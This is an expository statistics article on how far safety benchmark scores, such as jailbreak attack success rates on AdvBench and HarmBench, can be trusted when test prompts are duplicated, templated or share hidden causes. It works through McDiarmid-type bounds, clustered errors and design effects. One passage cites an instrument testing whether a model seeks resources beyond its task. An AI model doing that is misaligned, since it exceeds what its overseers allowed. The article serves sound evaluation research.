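# Concentration bounds for safety benchmark scores when test items are not independent draws

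## What a bounded-difference bound says about a benchmark score

A safety benchmark tests how often an AI model gives harmful answers. It consists of test cases called items, each usually a prompt with a rule for judging the answer. The model answers every prompt, and a judge, which may be a person, a keyword search or a second language model, rules on each answer. A formula then turns the rulings into one number, the score. The score is usually the share of answers ruled harmful, so 104 harmful answers to 520 prompts give a score of 20%. When the prompts try to talk a model into something it should refuse, researchers call this share an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate, which evaluators compute from one set of attacks to learn about another quantity, the target quantity (or estimand, in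 statistics).

Concentration inequalities bound the probability that a random number falls far from its expected value. The bounded-difference inequality, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989, fits benchmark scores well because it holds at every sample size and harm rate, and its only condition on the scoring formula is a limit on how much one item can move the score. But it requires the items to be independent draws. In *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) note that evaluators commonly compute error bars as if test questions were independent coin flips, which they find implausible for benchmarks that combine related subjects. Independence is even less plausible for safety benchmarks, because their builders write prompts by hand, generate dozens from one template, discard those that a reference model handles well, or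 write the next prompt after reading the last answer.

### Where chance enters

Chance can affect a score in three ways. The benchmark might have included different prompts. The model, which samples its words at random, might have answered the same prompts differently. The judge might have scored the same answers differently. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of benchmark scores into corresponding scenario, generation and judge components.

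For the prompts and the answers, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the bookkeeping. Let $A(x,\epsilon)$ be the result on prompt $x$ when the model's random choices are $\epsilon$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The left side is the total variance of one result. The first term on the right comes from prompts that differ in how often they elicit harmful answers, and the last term comes from the model answering the same prompt in different ways. We cannot separate the two terms using a single run. If one model answers every prompt harmfully 30% of the time, and another always answers 30% of the prompts harmfully and never the rest, both produce zeros and ones with a variance of 0.21 per item. All the variance in the first model's results comes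 from varying answers to the same prompt, whereas in the second's it comes from which prompts were sampled.

The choice of judges can affect a score more than the choice of prompts or the random variation in a model's answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate answers from four models to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Differences between items in the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%, but Messing counts a prompt together with its answer as one item, so this figure combines the effect of which prompts were chosen with random variation in the answers.

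In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, switching judges changed scores more than rerunning the same judge. Ten reruns of one judge gave a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric, while three different judges gave 0.100 to 0.221 on the same scale. Each judge rated consistently, but some were more generous on average than others. Reruns are not always this consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), noise within the same question made up 44.7% of the variance in single ratings. Judging noise mattered less in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which used a fixed panel of three judges. There, resampling the answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as repeating the judging. Using a panel averages out much of the noise in a single judge's rating, which may explain most of the difference between these two results.

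For a concentration bound, the size of each source of variation matters less than whether it affects items separately or all at once. Fresh randomness in each judge call affects only one item and averages out over many items, but a strict judge is strict on all 520 answers, so that effect does not average out. *CyclicJudge* shows this on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. A single rating varied most with the scenario, yet the judges' constant offsets accounted for over 94% of the variance of the benchmark score at its default settings.

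### Two inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality covers sums. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent random numbers, with $X_i$ always between $a_i$ and $b_i$, and let $S_n$ be their sum. Write $\mathbb{P}$ for probability and $\mathbb{E}$ for expected value. For every distance $t>0$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|S_n-\mathbb{E}S_n|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i (b_i-a_i)^2}\right).$$

Narayan (2026) stresses in *Scalar concentration inequalities* that the $X_i$ must be independent but need not share a distribution, so a benchmark can mix easy and hard prompts.

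McDiarmid's inequality replaces the sum with almost any formula. The $X_i$ need not even be numbers: Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, lets each come from a completely arbitrary set. So $X_i$ can be a whole tested item, meaning the prompt, the sampled answer and the ruling together. Let $f$ be the scoring formula. Its bounded-difference constant $c_i$ is the most that the score can change when someone replaces item $i$ and leaves the others alone. If the $X_i$ are independent, then

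$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(X_1,\dots,X_n)-\mathbb{E}f(X_1,\dots,X_n)|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

For a plain average of results between 0 and 1, each $c_i$ is $1/n$ and the two inequalities coincide.

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated error probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the half-width, the distance on either side of the score within which the expected score lies with probability at least $1-\delta$:

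$$t=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\ln(2/\delta)\,\textstyle\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

The 2 inside the logarithm accounts for errors in both directions. It is easy to leave out, as in Narayan's slides, which give the two-sided McDiarmid inequality without it.

### The proof, and the line that needs independence

Zhao, in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, proves the inequality by revealing the items one at a time and watching the forecast of the final score. After $i$ items the forecast is

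$$Z_i=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X_1,\dots,X_n)\mid X_1,\dots,X_i\big].$$

The forecast $Z_0$, made before any item is seen, is the expected score, and $Z_n$, made after the last item, is the score itself. The error $f-\mathbb{E}f$ is therefore the sum of the $n$ changes $Z_i-Z_{i-1}$. The sequence of forecasts is a martingale, which means that the expected next change is zero given everything seen so far. This is true even when the items are dependent.

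Next comes a limit on each change. Suppose the first $i-1$ items have turned out to be $x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}$, and compare two values, $u$ and $v$, that item $i$ might take. The forecast after seeing $u$ is

$$Z_i(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},u,X_{i+1},\dots,X_n)\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\,X_i=u\big].$$

If the items are independent, the unseen ones have the same distribution whether item $i$ is $u$ or $v$. The condition after the bar then makes no difference, and both forecasts average over the same possible futures:

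$$Z_i(u)-Z_i(v)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_1,\dots,u,X_{i+1},\dots,X_n)-f(x_1,\dots,v,X_{i+1},\dots,X_n)\big].$$

The two scores inside the brackets differ only in item $i$, so their difference is at most $c_i$ for every outcome of the later items, and also on average. Hence the forecast $Z_i$ lies in an interval of length $c_i$. This step, which Zhao writes out in an earlier edition of the notes, is the only one in the proof that uses independence.

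Without independence, seeing $u$ fixes item $i$, which can move the score by at most $c_i$, but it also changes the expected result of every unseen item, which can move the forecast much further. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to this second effect. When items share a hidden cause, each result updates the estimate of that cause and shifts the forecast for all the remaining items.

The rest is algebra. Hoeffding's lemma states that a random number $D$ with mean zero, confined to an interval of length $\ell$, satisfies $\mathbb{E}[e^{sD}]\le e^{s^2\ell^2/8}$ for every $s$. Applying it to the changes one after another, from the last back to the first, gives

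$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(Z_n-Z_0)}\big]\le \exp\!\Big(\frac{s^2}{8}\sum_i c_i^2\Big).$$

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random number reaches a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. So for every $s>0$,

$$\mathbb{P}(Z_n-Z_0\ge t)\le\exp\!\Big(-st+\frac{s^2}{8}\sum_i c_i^2\Big).$$

Setting $s=4t/\sum_i c_i^2$ minimizes the right side, which becomes $\exp(-2t^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$. Applying the same argument to $-f$ bounds errors in the other direction, and adding the two probabilities gives the factor 2. These last steps require only that each change has mean zero and lies in a bounded interval, which is why the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies to any martingale whose changes are bounded.

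### The bound for 520 prompts

Take a benchmark of 520 prompts, scored as the plain share of harmful answers. Changing one result moves the score by at most $1/520$, so the squared constants add up to $520\times(1/520)^2=1/520$. With $\delta=0.05$, the half-width is

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{1040}}\approx 0.0596,$$

or about 6.0 percentage points. (Without the factor 2 it would come out at 5.4.) A score of 20% puts the expected score between 14% and 26%, if the 520 items are independent.

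The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so cutting it to 3 points takes about 2,080 prompts, and cutting it to 1 point takes about 18,400. It is also wider than the error bar most evaluators would report, which comes from the normal approximation and is 3.4 points at a score of 20%. The normal approximation uses the variance of the observed results, while the bounded-difference bound allows for the largest variance possible for results between 0 and 1. The gap is largest for rare harms. A model with no harmful answers in 520 still gets an upper limit near 6%, while exact bounds for zero failures give a much lower limit.

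### Constants for other scores

Many benchmarks weight their items, average over hazard categories, or report the worst category. The same inequality applies to all of these scores, with different constants. The half-widths below are for 520 independent items at 95% confidence.

| Score | Constant for one item | Sum of squared constants | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | 6.0 points |
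| Weighted average, weights $w_i$ adding up to 1 | $w_i$ | $\sum_i w_i^2$ | 15.5 points if 20 severe prompts carry half the weight |
| Average of $K$ category averages, $m_k$ items in category $k$ | $1/(Km_k)$ | $\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k 1/m_k$ | 6.0 points for ten categories of 52; 13.9 if five hold 99 items and five hold 5 |
| Worst category average | $1/m_k$ | $\sum_k 1/m_k$ | 59.6 points for ten categories of 52 |
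| Worst single item | $1$ | $n$ | 3,097 points |

Lin and colleagues give the constant for the average of category averages. They also give a coarser version that treats each category average as one variable, with constant $1/K$. Its constants are larger, but it requires independence only between categories.

The bound of 31 units in the last row gives no information, because a score that is 1 if any answer was harmful and 0 otherwise can never be more than 1 unit from its expected value. The bound in the worst-category row is nearly as weak, and a cruder argument gives a tighter one. If we apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of the ten categories with a tenth of the error probability, then with probability at least 95%, all ten averages lie within 24 points of their expected values. The worst average therefore lies within 24 points of the worst expected value.

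The bound's centre has changed as well as its width. McDiarmid's inequality places the worst-category score near its own expected value, and the expected value of a maximum is higher than the maximum of the expected values. If all ten categories have a true harm rate of 10%, the highest of ten averages over 52 items will typically be around 16% or 17%. An evaluator who wants the true rate of the worst category should use the cruder argument, which gives a bound centred on that rate.

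Repeated sampling needs similar care. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) analyzes a score built from $m$ generations for each of $n$ prompts from each of three sources of text. The score subtracts one gap between two sources from another, and the two gaps share a source. If each generation's value lies between $-A$ and $A$, changing one generation from the shared source can move the score by up to $4A/(mn)$, and changing one from either of the other sources can move it by up to $2A/(mn)$. The squared constants add up to $24A^2/(mn)$, so the bound shrinks as fast with more generations per prompt as with more prompts.

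When a harm score uses ten answers to each of the 520 prompts, the half-width depends on whether the harm rate is for those prompts or for a wider population of prompts. Ten answers to one prompt are independent only once the prompt is fixed. For the harm rate on the 520 prompts themselves, each answer is therefore an independent unit with constant $1/5200$, and the half-width is 1.9 points. For the harm rate on a wider population, the independent unit is a prompt with all ten of its answers. Its constant is $1/520$, and the half-width is 6.0 points, the same as with one answer per prompt.

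### Two assumptions that have little to do with each other

Anyone can check the bounded-differences condition from the scoring formula alone, without seeing the prompts. For a plain average, each constant is $1/n$ whether the prompts came from a random number generator, a single red-teamer or a template filled in with 520 names. Independence depends on how the items were generated or selected, so it cannot be checked from the formula.

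In an extreme case, the benchmark consists of 520 copies of one prompt that share one result, so either all 520 answers are harmful or none is. Each constant is still $1/520$, since replacing one result in the formula would still move the average by that much. But the score is always 0 or 1, so if the probability of harm is 30%, the score misses its expected value of 0.3 by at least 30 points every time. Applying the inequality as if the results were independent would put the probability of a miss of more than 6.0 points at no more than 5%.

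In the proof, the forecast starts at 0.3. The first item reveals the whole score, so the forecast jumps to 0 or 1. That is a range of length 1, but the proof allowed only $1/520$. The other 519 items don't change the forecast. Adding more copies shrinks the calculated half-width but not the real error.

Selection can break independence less obviously. Combes warns that independent random variables generally become dependent after conditioning on an event that involves them jointly. Suppose a builder draws 520 prompts independently but keeps the list only if a reference model fails on exactly half of them. If the model failed on one prompt, it is then slightly less likely to have failed on the next. Combes makes an exception for a condition that splits into a separate condition on each variable. A filter that tests each prompt by itself fits this exception, so the draws remain independent,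 but they now come from a different population.

### Expected value over what?

McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far the score is likely to fall from $\mathbb{E}f$, but it doesn't identify $\mathbb{E}f$. Zhao gives an example from colouring random graphs, where one can prove that the answer concentrates around its mean without knowing the mean. A benchmark score has a more practical version of this problem, because its expected value depends on what one imagines redrawing.

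*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two readings of a score. NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. When we estimate the harm rate on this list, the prompts are fixed and chance comes from the answers and the rulings, but when we estimate the rate on similar prompts, chance also comes from the choice of prompts. A safety team may instead want the harm rate in deployment, where real users write the prompts and nobody has sampled from them.

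Chouldechova and colleagues define the target with an ideal criterion of harm and a distribution of harmful requests, and treat the actual judge and prompts as imperfect stand-ins. A judge that misses a third of the harmful answers lowers the expected score but doesn't change the half-width. The rule for combining attempts can also change the target. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the expected score is 1% with one attempt per prompt, but 39.5% if an evaluator counts a prompt as broken when any of 50 independent attempts works. Each prompt still contributes a 0 or a 1, so the half-width is 6.0 points under either rule.

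If the evaluator asks the copied prompt 520 times again, this time with fresh randomness for each answer and each ruling, the results are independent and the bound is correct. With 95% probability, the score lies within 6.0 points of the harm rate on that prompt. But the evaluator has made only one draw for estimating the harm rate over a population of prompts. Whether the 6.0-point bound is valid for a hand-written list therefore depends on which expected value the score is meant to estimate.

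## Correcting the bound for groups of related items

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the harm rate on a wider population of prompts, and the benchmark contains ten paraphrases of each of 52 questions. The 520 results are dependent because a model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the other nine. Its answer to a question about malware, however, is weak evidence about its answer to one about forged prescriptions. An item family (a cluster, in statistics) is a group of items made from one template, topic or source. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard survey treatment of such groups to language-model evaluation. He treats the questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population", and when questions come in families, he assumes only that the families are independent draws.

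There is a good case for treating the list as a sample, since people read benchmark scores to learn about prompts outside it. Assuming that families are independent is also much weaker than assuming that items are, because it puts no limit on the dependence inside a family. Someone who generated items from templates can look up which template each one came from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds*, argue that it is often much easier to decide whether two data points are dependent than to measure how strongly.

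Evaluation tools have started to include this correction. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a software library that computes error bars by resampling whole families of items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, to test whether a model seeks resources beyond its task, and treats the question as the independent unit.

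### One coordinate per family

In McDiarmid's inequality, an independent coordinate can be a whole family, with all its prompts, answers and rulings. Let family $k$ contain $m_k$ of the $n$ items. Replacing the family changes at most $m_k$ results, and each of them moves a plain average by at most $1/n$, so the family's bounded-difference constant is $m_k/n$. If the families are independent,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2n^2}{\sum_k m_k^2}\right),\qquad t=\frac1n\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(2/\delta)\textstyle\sum_k m_k^2}.$$

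For other scores, the family's constant is at most the sum of its items' constants.

The proof now reveals the results one family at a time. Because the families are independent, the results of one family don't change the distribution of those not yet revealed, so the step that failed for dependent items now holds. Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, proves a more general inequality that allows dependence between blocks, such as these families, and uses a matrix to measure its strength. For independent blocks, that matrix is the identity and his result reduces to the one above.

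With equal families of $m$ items, $\sum_k m_k^2=nm$ and the half-width grows by $\sqrt m$. For 520 prompts in 52 families of ten it rises from 6.0 to 18.8 points, which is exactly the half-width for 52 independent prompts. The bound gives no credit for the other nine paraphrases because they might be perfect copies. Kaplan's 180 paraphrases likewise count as 30, with a half-width of 24.8 points instead of 10.1. (Kaplan can detect much smaller changes by comparing two versions of a model on the same questions.)

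Uneven family sizes widen the bound. If one family holds 100 of the 520 prompts and the rest form 42 families of ten, the half-width is 31.1 points. The evaluator could reduce it to 20.7 points by averaging within each family first and then across the 43 families. This lowers the large family's weight from 19% to 2.3%, so the score estimates how often a typical template elicits harm instead of how often a prompt does when common templates count for more.

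### Dependency graphs

Families sometimes overlap. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes WildJailbreak as a set of adversarial prompts made by rewriting plain harmful requests with two to seven randomly sampled jailbreak tactics. Two of these prompts can share a request, a tactic, both or neither, so no single list of families covers all the links between prompts.

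A dependency graph can represent them. Each item is a point, and a line joins two items that may be dependent. The graph must have the property that two sets of items with no line between them are independent. Svante Janson proved a version of Hoeffding's inequality for such graphs in 2004. As Zhang (2021), in *When Janson meets McDiarmid*, states it for a sum of variables with ranges $c_i$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(S_n-\mathbb{E}S_n\ge t\big)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\chi_f(G)\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

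The quantity $\chi_f(G)$ is the fractional chromatic number of the graph $G$. The ordinary chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The fractional version also lets a point divide its weight among several colour classes, which sometimes lowers the total. For example, five items in a ring need three colours, but their fractional chromatic number is 2.5.

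Janson's proof relies on items of the same colour being independent. With 52 families of ten items, each item in a family needs a different colour, so the graph needs ten colours, each containing one item from every family. The score is then the average of ten averages, each over 52 independent items. Because the exponential function is convex, the quantity $\mathbb{E}[e^{s(f-\mathbb{E}f)}]$ for the overall average is no larger than the largest such quantity for the ten averages. Hoeffding's bound for 52 items therefore applies to the full score, and the two-sided half-width is again 18.8 points.

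Zhang and colleagues extend the approach from sums to any score with bounded differences. They merge items into groups until the edges between groups form a forest, a graph without cycles. Their measure of dependence, the forest complexity, is the sum of the squared group sizes plus an extra term for each remaining edge. When the items form separate families, each family of $m_k$ items becomes one group and no edges remain, so the forest complexity is $\sum_k m_k^2$ and the bound is the group version of McDiarmid's inequality.

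The methods agree when all families are the same size but can differ otherwise. Zhang gives an example with nine variables of equal range $c$, three of them mutually dependent and six independent. The coefficient of $c^2$ in the denominator is 27 in Janson's bound, 20.25 in Zhang's refinement and 15 if we merge the three dependent variables into one family.

Janson's bound is tighter than merging linked items when families overlap. Take a simplified jailbreak benchmark that combines each of 52 requests with each of ten tactics. Every item is linked to every other, directly or through other items, so merging them produces one family of 520 and a useless bound. For Janson's bound, the evaluator can instead assign the items 52 colours, each covering ten items that share neither request nor tactic. The half-width is then 42.9 points, the same as for ten independent prompts. It is this wide because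 the tactic may matter most to the result, and the benchmark may contain only ten independent draws of it.

### The design effect

The group bound allows for families whose results agree completely. Real paraphrases agree less than that, and the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ measures how much: it is the correlation between the results of two items from the same family. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$ and each family has $m$ items, then the variance of the average consists of $n$ variances and $n(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$, all divided by $n^2$:

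$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The term in brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced. For $m=10$ and $\rho=0.1$ it is 1.9, so the 520 prompts are as informative as about 274 independent ones. At a score of 20%, the normal approximation then gives a half-width of 4.7 points, compared with 3.4 for independent items and 18.8 for the guaranteed bound. If the paraphrases agreed completely, the half-width would be 10.9 points. The guaranteed bound is still wider because it holds for every harm rate and sample size.

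No theorem justifies putting the effective sample of 274 into Hoeffding's inequality, which would give 8.2 points. A correlation determines the variance of a score but not the probability of extreme scores. Suppose a benchmark has two families of 260 items with a harm rate of 50%. In each family, all items share one result with probability 10% and are independent otherwise. Then $\rho=0.1$ and the effective sample is about 19. Hoeffding's inequality for 19 independent items would limit the probability of a score of 0% or 100% to about 0.015%. The true probability is at least 0.5%, because the items within each family share one result in both families 1% of the time, and the two results match in half of those cases.

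An evaluator also has to estimate $\rho$, or the variance itself, from the results. Miller's clustered standard error does this without assuming that all pairs in a family have the same correlation. Let $s_{i,c}$ be the result on item $i$ of family $c$ and $\bar s$ the score. The estimated variance is

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\bar s)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2.$$

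If the results in a family deviate from the score in the same direction, the sum of their deviations is large, and so is its square, whereas independent deviations mostly cancel.

The table gives the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors that Miller found for Anthropic models on three capability tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The correlations and effective sample sizes follow from these ratios if we treat the families as equal in size, which is only roughly true for the two reading tests.

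| Test | Questions | Families | Ratio of standard errors | Implied $\rho$ | Effective sample | $\sqrt{\text{average family size}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,034 | 4.0 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,891 | 1.8 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 707 | 3.2 |

The last column approximates the widening that the group bound would apply. The measured effect is fairly close to that for DROP but small for RACE-H. Two reading tests with the same basic design can have very different correlations, so a value of $\rho$ borrowed from another benchmark is a weak basis for an error bar.

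Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are few families. Each family contributes one squared sum, so their precision depends on the number of families, however many items each one holds. They also come out too small on average, because the formula measures deviations from the observed score, which the families' own results have pulled towards them. With $K$ equal families, the estimated variance averages $(K-1)/K$ of the true variance. If the whole benchmark is one family, the deviations add up to zero and so does the standard error, although the true uncertainty is then at its greatest. (The same happens when no answer is harmful, whatever the number of families.)

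Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and note that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Their clusters are language models, but the same problem arises when the clusters are item families. The example with 52 families just passes this minimum, but a benchmark with ten hazard categories, treated as ten families, does not.

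Fitting a statistical model to the family effects does not remove the difficulty. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests with 250 families and found clustered standard errors 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary ones, depending on family size and correlation. In an early version of the experiment, a model with a random effect for each family estimated the family effect at exactly zero in weakly clustered data, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that there was no clustering to correct.

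### Dependence that fades with distance

Other bounds replace separate families with dependence that weakens along a sequence. Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, define a coefficient $\bar\eta_{ij}$ for every pair of positions $i<j$. Fix everything before item $i$ and compare two possible values of that item. The coefficient is the largest change this can make to the probability of any event involving items $j$ to $n$, over all possible histories. Let $H$ be the largest value of $1+\sum_{j>i}\bar\eta_{ij}$ over the positions $i$. For a plain average, their inequality is

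$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\!\left(-\frac{nt^2}{2H^2}\right).$$

The coefficients fill the gap in McDiarmid's proof because they limit how much one result can change the forecast for the unseen items. Independent items have $H=1$, and the half-width for 520 prompts is then 11.9 points, twice McDiarmid's. Kontorovich and Ramanan acknowledge that their constants are not sharp. If each item depends only on the one before, and changing an item shifts the probability of any event for the next by at most $\theta<1$, then $H$ is at most $1/(1-\theta)$ however long the sequence is. Paulin obtains a similar result by cutting the sequence into blocks about as long as its mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting point has little effect.

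This suits data with a natural order. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, use inequalities for dependent variables to study how well language models learn from sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), where each token follows the last. The order of prompts in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, but the coefficients depend on it. Suppose each of 52 families consists of ten copies with one shared result. If the file lists the families one after another, $H$ is 10. If it cycles through the 52 families ten times, the first item carries information about item 469, so $H$ is 469. The score and its real error are the same in both files. Even listing the families one after another gives a half-width of 119 points, compared with 18.8 from the group bound.

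Estimating the coefficients is even harder. Each is a maximum over every possible history of harmful and harmless results, and the 500th item has $2^{499}$ possible histories, of which the evaluator has seen one. Running the model again produces new answers to the same prompts, so it doesn't provide a second draw of the benchmark. An evaluator could pool information across positions in a long, stable sequence, but there is little reason to expect that stability when the prompts come from different authors and sources. Paulin notes that Katalin Marton's related methods can handle variables without a natural order, but they require limits on how strongly the variables influence one another, which an evaluator rarely has either.

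### Duplicates and templates in safety benchmarks

AdvBench is a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* describes them as distinct, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a calculation for approximately independent trials to them. *Intent Laundering* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the requests are either distinct or approximately independent. It found that more than 45% were near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, had less duplication than AdvBench, but 16% of its prompts were still duplicates at the same threshold, compared with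 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of matching size.

The half-width depends on the sizes of the duplicate groups as well as on these percentages. Suppose 57 of the AdvBench prompts, or 11%, have no close match. If the other 463 form pairs, the group bound gives a half-width of about 8.2 points. If they form groups of ten, the half-width is about 18 points, and if they are all variations on one request, the bound is uninformative. Duplicates matter less for HarmBench, where the half-width grows only from 6.8 to 7.3 points if 16% of the 400 text prompts are duplicates in pairs.

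Textual similarity is also an imperfect guide to dependence. *Intent Laundering* argues that a refusal or an answer to one prompt in a group of duplicates is enough to judge the model on that intent, which amounts to assuming $\rho$ is close to 1. This may be right for rewordings of a request that the model always refuses, but a model near the edge of refusing might refuse one wording and answer another. Measurements of the intra-cluster correlation of harmful answers seem scarce, and those from reading and mathematics tests are a poor substitute. An evaluator with results for individual prompts could easily compute this correlation for AdvBench once someone has decided which prompts to group.

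Some prompts also appear in more than one benchmark. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that about 10% of its 313 forbidden prompts come from AdvBench and another 10% from a collection called DAN. Similar scores on StrongREJECT and AdvBench are therefore not entirely independent evidence, and an evaluator who pools the two lists counts some prompts twice.

### Families that no label shows

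The main objection to this approach is that the evaluator has to know which prompts belong to the same family. Prompts with no words in common can still be related because the same person wrote them, they came from the same forum, or the same piece of safety training governs how a model responds to them. If the labels miss such a link, the group bound loses its guarantee and the clustered standard error leaves out the covariance between those prompts.

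A weak correlation that is hard to detect can reduce the effective sample size more than a stronger, visible one. Suppose five people wrote the 520 prompts, 104 each, in topic groups of about ten. Results correlate at 0.1 within a topic and at 0.02 between different topics by the same author, which would be hard to notice in the data. Each item shares a topic with about nine others and an author with about 94 more, so the design effect is about $1+9(0.1)+94(0.02)=3.78$. The effective sample size falls from 274, with topic correlation alone, to about 138. The author correlation is a fifth as strong as the topic correlation, but it adds about twice as much variance because it applies to about ten times as many pairs.

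Grouping items broadly can answer part of this objection. The bound stays valid when an evaluator merges families that are in fact independent, so in doubtful cases the evaluator can group items by author instead of by topic, for instance. But having fewer groups widens the interval, and with five authors its half-width is 60.7 points. Broad grouping isn't safe for clustered standard errors, because it leaves so few families. With five equal families, the estimated variance is on average 20% too low, and the multiplier should be about 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96.

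The evaluator also needs a reason to stop merging items into larger families. Zhang notes that a graph with a line between every pair of items is a valid dependency graph for any set of variables. An evaluator who cannot rule out any of the lines has to use that graph, which gives a bound with a half-width of 136 points however many items there are. Records of each prompt's author, source and template can justify removing some of the lines. But if all the items share a cause, such as a strict judge, the whole benchmark is one family despite those records.

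## Correcting the bound for a shared hidden factor

The half-width of 136 points for a single family allows for a judge who could turn a score of 0% into 100%. If no plausible judge would move the harm rate by more than a few points, a much narrower bound should be possible. Lin and colleagues derive one by keeping McDiarmid's inequality for the variation among items and adding a term for the shared hidden factor. That term doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows.

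### Exchangeable items

The result applies to exchangeable items, whose joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. If three items are exchangeable, a harmful answer followed by two harmless ones is as probable as two harmless answers followed by a harmful one. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but so are some dependent items, such as the 520 copies of one prompt with one shared result, since reordering them changes nothing.

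A sequence is infinitely exchangeable if it could continue forever with every finite stretch exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, every such sequence has the same distribution as one generated in two steps. First, a random hidden factor $\Theta$ fixes a probability distribution for single items, and then all the items are drawn independently from that distribution.

When each result is either harmful or harmless, the hidden factor is in effect a hidden harm rate. Suppose the rate is 15% or 25% with equal probability. If we knew which, earlier results wouldn't help us predict the next one, but since we don't, each result gives us a little evidence about the rate and therefore about later results. The shared factor thus breaks McDiarmid's proof, which assumes the results are independent.

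The covariance between two items equals the variance of the hidden mean, so it can't be negative. In this example, the hidden rate has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the correlation between any two items is $0.0025/0.16\approx0.016$.

### Splitting the error in two

Let $f$ be a score with bounded-difference constants $c_1,\dots,c_n$, and let $M=\mathbb{E}[f\mid\Theta]$ be its expected value once the hidden factor is fixed. The error of the score has two parts:

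$$f-\mathbb{E}f=W+U,\qquad W=f-M,\qquad U=M-\mathbb{E}f.$$

$W$ is the sampling error for a given value of the hidden factor. $U$ is how far that value moves the expected score from its overall average.

Given $\Theta$ the items are independent, so every step of McDiarmid's proof holds and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sW}\mid\Theta\big]\le\exp\!\Big(\frac{s^2}{8}\sum_i c_i^2\Big).$$

The bound also requires $U$ to be sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\sigma_{\text{mix}}^2$, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[e^{sU}]\le\exp(s^2\sigma_{\text{mix}}^2/2)$ for every $s$. A mean-zero normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$ satisfies this with equality, so the condition limits how heavy the tails of $U$ can be. The proxy is never smaller than the variance of $U$ and can be much larger.

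Since $U$ depends only on $\Theta$, we can average over the items first and over the factor afterwards:

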